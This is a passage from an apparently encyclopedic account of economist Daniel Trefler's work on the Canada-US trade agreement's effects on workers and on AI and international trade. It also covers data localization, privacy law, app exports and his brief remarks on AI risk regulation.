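In *Gains from Trade when Firms Matter* (2012), Trefler and Marc Melitz placed these results in a broader theory. Melitz, a Harvard economist, had built the standard model of trade between firms of unequal productivity. They describe three sources of gain from trade: more variety, the movement of workers and capital to better firms, and innovation encouraged by larger markets. The Canadian studies provide evidence for the second and third. They illustrate the first with two identical countries, which would have no reason to trade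 under Heckscher-Ohlin theory. Each country has 12 workers, and each variety of a product takes 4 workers in overhead and 1 more per unit. Alone, a country can make 8 units of one variety or 2 units each of two. If each country specialises in one variety and they swap half their output, both get 4 units of each.

It is less clear how much the differences between firms add to a country's total gain from trade. VoxEU, a site where economists summarise their research, describes a 2012 challenge by Costas Arkolakis, Arnaud Costinot and Andrés Rodríguez-Clare. They showed that in a whole class of trade models, the total gain depends on the same two numbers whether or not firms differ: the share of spending that goes to domestic goods, and how strongly trade responds to trade costs. Evidence that production moved to better plants is therefore good evidence about how Canada gained, but does not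 by itself justify a larger estimate of the total.

### Following the workers

Brian Kovak and Trefler's Toronto colleague Peter Morrow, his co-author on factor content, followed individual workers, which none of these studies did. They used a 10 percent sample of Canadian tax records from 1984 to 2004 to track about 84,000 people born between 1940 and 1964 who had worked in manufacturing just before the agreement. They assigned each person the tariff cuts of their original industry, even if the person later left it, and compared people of similar age, pay and job history whose industries had lost different amounts of protection. The figures below are for a typical gap between a heavily and a lightly affected industry, 6.4 points for the Canadian tariff and 2.5 for the American.

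They separated people who had steady work before the agreement from those whose work was less steady. Over 16 years, a larger Canadian tariff cut reduced the second group's time at their original employer by about five and a half months. They mostly made up the time by working in other factories, construction and services, and neither their total years of work nor their total earnings fell by a statistically detectable amount. People with steady work also had no detectable loss of earnings.

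The worst effects were on people with patchy employment records at firms with at least 1,000 workers. For them, a larger Canadian tariff cut raised the chance of a permanent layoff by 3 percentage points, from an average of 17 percent, and reduced earnings over the 16 years by 7 percent. A larger American tariff cut raised their earnings by 5.2 percent, so those who faced both lost less than 2 percent.

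American workers lost far more when imports from China surged. In a study by David Autor and colleagues, a comparable gap in exposure cost steadily employed workers 38 percent of a year's pay over 16 years. Kovak and Morrow's equivalent figure is 2.3 percent, even though imports from the United States grew about four times as much relative to the Canadian market. They think this is mainly because the agreement opened both countries' markets. Workers leaving shrinking industries moved into related ones that were gaining American customers, and the tariff cuts caused no detectable rise in mass layoffs. Chinese imports did cause mass layoffs in Canada, so Canadian workers do not adjust well to every rise in imports. Kovak and Morrow's explanation is plausible, but a direct test would require Canada to have cut the same tariffs alone, which it never did.

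The tax records are much better evidence than national employment totals, and they support Trefler's view that the harm to displaced workers was mostly short-run. Trefler had written that one in eight jobs disappeared, a 12 percent fall in employment, but The New York Times took this to mean that one in eight workers lost their jobs. Kovak and Morrow found that employment grew much more slowly through 2004 in industries with deeper Canadian tariff cuts, but nearly two-thirds of the shortfall came from those industries hiring fewer people new to the labour force. They also found more layoffs at large firms, whereas standard models predict that import competition does the most damage at small, unproductive ones.

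The study's earnings results cover only people born by 1964 who already had a factory job. They exclude, for example, someone who left school in 1990 and would once have found work in a clothing factory. It is still unknown what, if anything, such people lost.

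## Artificial intelligence and trade: the work with Avi Goldfarb and Ruiqi Sun

By 2017, when Canada, the United States and Mexico were renegotiating NAFTA, most tariffs between them were gone, and American negotiators were now objecting to Canadian and Mexican rules on privacy, data storage and access to software code. Trefler began writing about AI that year with Avi Goldfarb, a Rotman colleague who studies digital markets and privacy. They wrote *AI and International Trade* (2017) for an NBER conference on the economics of AI, and it later became a chapter in a book Goldfarb co-edited.

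Trefler thanked CIFAR's programme on institutions for supporting the work. The chapter cites a 2017 paper he wrote with Wendy Dobson and Julia Tory when discussing how internet data crosses borders. In *Taming the machine*, a 2025 Rotman Executive Summary podcast from his business school, he said he had spent many years studying business uses of AI with colleagues at the Creative Destruction Lab, Rotman's programme for start-ups.

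### Scale, data and knowledge

Governments were already spending money to attract AI companies, and Goldfarb and Trefler asked when this was likely to work. They looked for economies of scale, which give large producers an advantage over small ones, and knowledge spillovers, in which one firm's research benefits others that did not pay for it.

AI has economies of scale in data, but they are complicated. The error in a statistical prediction shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, so a company needs four times as much data to halve it. Microsoft attributed the quality of Google's search engine to its size. Google used this kind of reasoning to reply that both companies had billions of searches, so extra data should make little difference. Microsoft answered that many searches are so rare that it might see only two or three examples of each. If people choose a search engine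 by how well it handles rare searches, the larger one attracts more users, collects more data and improves again.

Companies also need AI specialists, and the best earned millions of dollars a year. Goldfarb and Trefler treated staff as the main fixed cost, because much of the software was free and companies could often rent computers. A team is easier to afford if it has many uses. Google's parent company could use the same researchers for search, YouTube and self-driving cars, and share some data among those products. Economists call such savings economies of scope.

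The evidence on knowledge spillovers was mixed. Researchers publish their methods and move between countries, which spreads knowledge around the world. But companies were opening offices where particular scientists lived. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, chose Edmonton for its first office abroad because the AI researcher Richard Sutton lived there.

### When government support pays

The case for intervention is weak without scale or spillovers. Suppose a country has scientists, who can only build search engines, and other workers, who can build search engines or make clothes. Blocking a foreign search engine helps the scientists but can hurt the other workers and consumers.

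Goldfarb and Trefler then let scientists differ in ability. A search-engine company's profit, before it pays its chief scientist, is

profit = p(q) × r(a) − c(a)

where q is the scientist's quality, p(q) is the share of users the company attracts, a is its effort to sell advertising, and r and c are the revenue and cost of that effort. A better scientist brings in more users, which makes advertising more worthwhile, so the best scientists end up in the largest and most profitable companies.

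Strategic trade policy uses tariffs or subsidies to shift these profits from foreign firms to domestic ones. If a $1 billion subsidy wins $3 billion of profit from a foreign rival, the country gains a net $2 billion. But if anyone can start a search engine, new companies will keep entering until the profits are gone, and the subsidy just pays for too many search engines.

Scale in data could prevent this. Goldfarb and Trefler assumed that p(q) rises at an increasing rate, so each improvement in quality adds more users than the last. A few giants then dominate, and their data keeps newcomers out. If China subsidises the search engine Baidu or excludes Google, Baidu earns more and, in their account, China is better off. They compared this to Europe's subsidies for Airbus, which helped push the American manufacturer McDonnell Douglas out of the market for passenger jets and may have been worth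 the enormous cost.

They admitted that the assumption about p(q) was ad hoc. In their conclusion about China, they also counted the gain to Baidu's shareholders but not the loss to people who wanted Google. Ruiqi Sun, who later wrote two papers on AI with Trefler, has tried to measure both effects for the Great Firewall, China's system for blocking foreign websites and apps. Sun (2024) estimated that shifting profits to Chinese companies raised welfare by 4 percent, but that Chinese users lost more than that because they had to use inferior domestic products. The estimates depend on Sun's model of competition between apps, but they are a good reason to doubt that excluding Google was a net benefit to China.

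Support also does little for the country that pays for it if the resulting knowledge quickly spreads abroad. Goldfarb and Trefler illustrated this with a model in which each firm's productivity is proportional to Q^α, where Q is the industry's output and α is between 0 and 1. Suppose α is 0.1 and one country's AI industry is twice the size of another's. If firms learn only from others in their own country, Q is national output, and firms in the larger industry are about 7 percent more productive, which is enough in this model to capture the whole world market. If firms learn equally from firms everywhere, Q is world output and a subsidy creates no comparative advantage.

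Nobody had measured which case better described AI. A study of memory chips in the 1980s had found that the benefits of scale were entirely international. As evidence for the opposite case, Goldfarb and Trefler cited a finding that when a leading scientist dies, associated scientists produce less research. This is weak evidence that knowledge stays in one country, because a scientist's collaborators can live anywhere.

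Even a successful policy would probably increase inequality at the top and reduce the share of income that goes to workers, because it works by building very large and profitable companies. Goldfarb and Trefler wrote that such policies "do not lead to broad-based prosperity". They also expected companies to lobby for government money and foreign governments to retaliate, and thought AI had all the conditions that usually lead to a trade war.

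### Training scientists in Canada

In January 2017 Geoffrey Hinton and four colleagues proposed an institute in Canada that would train more graduates in machine learning than any other in the world. Governments backed the idea, and the Vector Institute opened in Toronto. Goldfarb and Trefler supported the plan, although they noted that most government attempts to create industrial clusters had failed. Research by the business scholar Michael Porter helped persuade them. It suggested that a good local supply of a key input, such as scientists, had contributed to many successful clusters.

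They preferred broad support for research and training to subsidies for chosen companies. In many economic models, an industry's leader has less reason to innovate than a newcomer, because its new product takes sales from its old one. They also saw two problems with Hinton's plan. Canada was too small to produce as much data as its rivals, and graduates might leave for Silicon Valley or China. To keep graduates in Canada, they suggested student loans like Singapore's, which graduates must repay if they don't work in the country for a minimum number of years.

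A third problem is that companies that train the largest models now spend far more on computing than on salaries, which has had a large effect on trade. Waugh (2026), in *Trade in AI-Related Products*, calculates that products used to build and run AI infrastructure made up 23 percent of US imports in 2025. Imports of these products had grown by 73 percent since 2023, compared with 3 percent for other imports. A company that only uses AI can still rent computers, as Goldfarb and Trefler expected. But training scientists is no longer nearly enough for a country that wants to build leading models, and a shortage of computers at home gives those scientists another reason to leave. High computing costs do support the other part of the argument, because they keep new rivals out.

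Most countries may have more to gain from using AI than from building it. The WTO projects in *AI to boost trade by nearly 40% by 2040* that AI could make world trade 34 to 37 percent larger by 2040. Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2026) estimate in *AI Meets Trade* that AI will add 0.1 to 0.95 percentage points a year to growth in income per person over the next decade, depending on the country. Countries that are slow to adopt AI can still benefit from cheaper imports, but in this model they become less competitive in the industries that AI affects most. These are projections, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but they suggest that a government that concentrates on attracting AI companies could neglect the larger gains from using AI.

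### Privacy law and data localization

Goldfarb and Trefler thought that strict privacy laws usually hold back local companies rather than protect them, although American negotiators tended to treat foreign privacy laws as disguised protectionism. Such laws also bind foreign companies that operate in the country, but they limit domestic start-ups most because young companies tend to grow at home first. In earlier work, Goldfarb and Catherine Tucker had found that online advertising in Europe became about 65 percent less effective after a change in privacy rules. That finding concerns advertising, not AI, but both rely heavily on personal data.

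If lax privacy laws help a country's AI industry, governments may compete to weaken their own. Goldfarb and Trefler therefore wanted trade agreements to harmonize privacy law. They took no position on how much privacy was best, but pointed out that if the United States persuaded Canada to weaken its privacy laws, Canadian AI companies would probably gain on American ones in the long run.

Privacy rules may also increase demand by making people trust a product more. Goldfarb and Trefler acknowledged this but thought the evidence was against it. Lee, Raghu and Shi (2025), who studied the effect of the European Union's privacy law on the world app market, argue that such rules can make consumers more willing to use foreign apps. If so, a strict law could help exporters in some markets.

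Data localization, which requires companies to store or process residents' data inside the country, is more likely to be protectionist. Foreign companies have to set up local facilities, and their AI experts may lose access to the data. Domestic companies gain an advantage, but everyone's predictions get worse because nobody can combine data from several countries. Goldfarb and Trefler had similar concerns about government data. If Ontario gave only Canadian companies access to its health records, which cover 14 million people, it would in effect be subsidizing them.

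Governments have since moved both toward and away from open data flows. IISD (2026), a sustainable development institute, counts 74 trade agreements with provisions on data flows and 44 with rules on localization, among the 477 in a database as of September 2025. But Chander (2026), in *The National Security Internet*, describes governments that require local companies, not just local servers, to hold personal data. The Global Solutions Initiative (2026) cites an OECD and WTO estimate that world exports would rise by 3.6 percent if every country allowed open data flows with safeguards, a policy close to what Goldfarb and Trefler recommended.

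They also correctly expected Chinese companies that relied heavily on AI to become household names abroad, though none was in 2017. They cited Trefler's work with John Sutton, which showed that developing countries often enter a market with low-quality products and then improve. In early 2025 millions of people downloaded a chatbot from the Chinese company DeepSeek within days of its breakthrough. Regulators in at least twelve European countries investigated it, according to *DeepSeek One Year Later* (2026), partly because it sent users' data to China. South Korea's regulator negotiated changes instead, and the service resumed there within ten weeks.

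DeepSeek also shows a limit to the 2017 analysis. IAPP's *DeepSeek and the China data question* explains that the company released its models for anyone to download, so a foreign business can run them on its own servers without sending data to China. Data localization does much less to protect domestic AI companies against such a rival. DeepSeek doesn't collect data from these users, which weakens the cycle in which more users bring better data, on which the search-engine model relies. When companies give their models away, knowledge crosses borders quickly, which makes national subsidies harder to justify.

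### AI in mobile apps

Sun was Trefler's research assistant in 2020 and 2021 and became a postdoctoral fellow at Toronto in 2023. In their first joint paper, *AI, Trade and Creative Destruction* (2022), they found that AI increased cross-border app downloads sixfold and doubled the number of apps countries exported. They estimated that AI raised welfare in 2020 by 2.5 to 10.6 percent, after allowing for the apps it drove out of the market.

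That paper linked patents only to broad categories of apps. In *The Impact of AI and Cross-Border Data Regulation on International Trade* (2023), Sun and Trefler linked them to individual apps, using data on 35,575 apps from 2015 to 2020 and 63,679 AI patents filed by the apps' developers. When someone in Nigeria opens a Swedish music app, Sweden is exporting a service. About 95 percent of the apps were free, so Sun and Trefler measured these exports by the number of foreign users each month.

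They used BERT, a language model from Google, to turn each app description and patent into a list of 768 numbers that represents its subject matter. They then scored how similar each app was to each of its developer's patents, counted scores below 0.2 as zero and added up the rest. An app whose developer has three AI patents, with scores of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, would get 0.8. As a check, they looked at apps known to run AI on the phone itself, and most had high scores.

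Companies may add AI to apps that are already popular, so a simple comparison would exaggerate its effect. Sun and Trefler therefore used an instrumental variable based on Heckscher-Ohlin theory. A country with plenty of AI expertise should use more AI, especially in the types of app that rely on it. They multiplied the AI scores of similar apps by a measure of the country's AI research, and counted only developers that had filed an AI patent by 2008. Apple opened its App Store that year, so those patents could hardly have been intended for apps in 2015.

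They found that moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of their AI measure increased an app's foreign users about 14-fold (2.67 in logarithms). The effect disappeared when they replaced the similarity scores with random ones, so the matching evidently captures a real relationship.

It is less clear that AI alone explains the result. Maggie Chen, an economist at George Washington University, raised two of the main concerns in *Discussant Comments on The Impact of AI and Cross-Border Data Regulation* (Chen, 2025). Developers can use open-source or licensed AI, which their own patents don't capture. And some apps, such as Google's office software and the big social networks, may have succeeded because they launched early and people wanted to use what others were using. Sun and Trefler compared apps from the same developer and controlled for the type of app and its country, which helps.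 But a company that invested early in AI may also have been early to make the types of app that use it most.

The estimate has since fallen to a quarter of the original multiple. By October 2024, when the paper was under review at the *American Economic Review*, Sun was reporting a still large effect of 1.26 in logarithms, or about 3.5-fold, for 27,727 apps. All these estimates use data that end in 2020, so they mostly concern tools such as recommendations and image recognition, not chatbots.

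### What the data restrictions did

Sun and Trefler also reported that restrictions on data flows halve the effect of AI, a finding that remained after the revision. In the 2023 version, AI increased the number of foreign users 13.2-fold in a country with no restrictions and 7.5-fold in an imaginary country that combines Indonesia's rules on data transfer, the strictest in the comparison, with Egypt's other digital restrictions.

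Those other restrictions account for most of the difference. They include limits on downloads, streaming and advertising, and requirements for a local office. With only Indonesia's rules on data transfer and storage, the effect of AI would fall from 13.2-fold to about 11.7-fold. The two kinds of restriction matter about equally in the estimates for the 25 largest economies. The result is therefore good evidence against restrictions on digital trade in general, and weaker evidence against data localization.

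Sun and Trefler's claim that the restrictive countries are usually autocracies is also doubtful. Of the eight large economies where restrictions reduced foreign app use most, only Egypt, China and Turkey are autocracies by the paper's definition. Indonesia, Nigeria, Pakistan and India count as democracies. The paper's conclusion puts the loss of foreign app use in autocracies at 50 to 75 percent, but the estimates for those three countries imply losses of 38 to 52 percent.

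Sun and Trefler also found knowledge spillovers in their 2023 paper. Among developers with no AI patents, apps that closely resembled other companies' AI patents had about 39 percent more foreign users. This supports the assumption in the 2017 chapter that AI companies learn from one another. But Sun and Trefler pooled patents from all countries, so the result can't show whether the knowledge stays in the country where it was developed, which a government needs to know before it pays for a subsidy.

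### Lectures and views on AI risk

Trefler has also lectured on the subject to wider audiences. In March 2024 he gave the Timlin Lecture at the University of Saskatchewan, titled "From the Rail to Wall Street: Societal Lessons for the Coming AI Tsunami", according to the University of Saskatchewan's *Timlin Public Lecture in Economics*. His Mackintosh Lecture at Queen's University two years later was subtitled "AI and Our Global Future". Neither lecture seems to be available as a text or recording.

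His academic papers on AI barely mention catastrophic risk. The 2017 chapter brings up Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk only to predict that their calls for action would encourage governments to spend money. The 2023 paper mentions Hinton's warnings about AI in a footnote, as evidence that language models work.

Trefler was much more direct in the Rotman Executive Summary podcast. He wanted governments to focus on extreme risks and to act before anything went wrong, even if a disaster was unlikely. His examples included foreign interference in elections and an autonomous AI agent that tries to find nuclear codes. He said that if AI did not offer such large benefits, "We would regulate it out of existence."

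He saw little point in regulating AI as a single thing, and preferred rules for particular uses. He thought the European Union, which sets stricter rules for riskier uses, was doing about as well as anyone could. Companies rush to release products because they fear a rival will do it first, and he argued that governments could restrain them by agreeing on common principles. This resembles his earlier argument for harmonizing privacy law. He also regretted that California's governor had vetoed a bill requiring safety tests after the tech industry objected. He said such tests usually cost companies 1 to 3 percent of their research budgets. But he wanted governments to leave innovative start-ups alone.

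He made these remarks in an interview and did not estimate how likely any of the disasters were. He also named TikTok and the Chinese carmaker BYD as security risks because of the data they collect. His work with Sun gives some idea of what it would cost to restrict such companies, but it doesn't measure how much safer the restrictions would make anyone.
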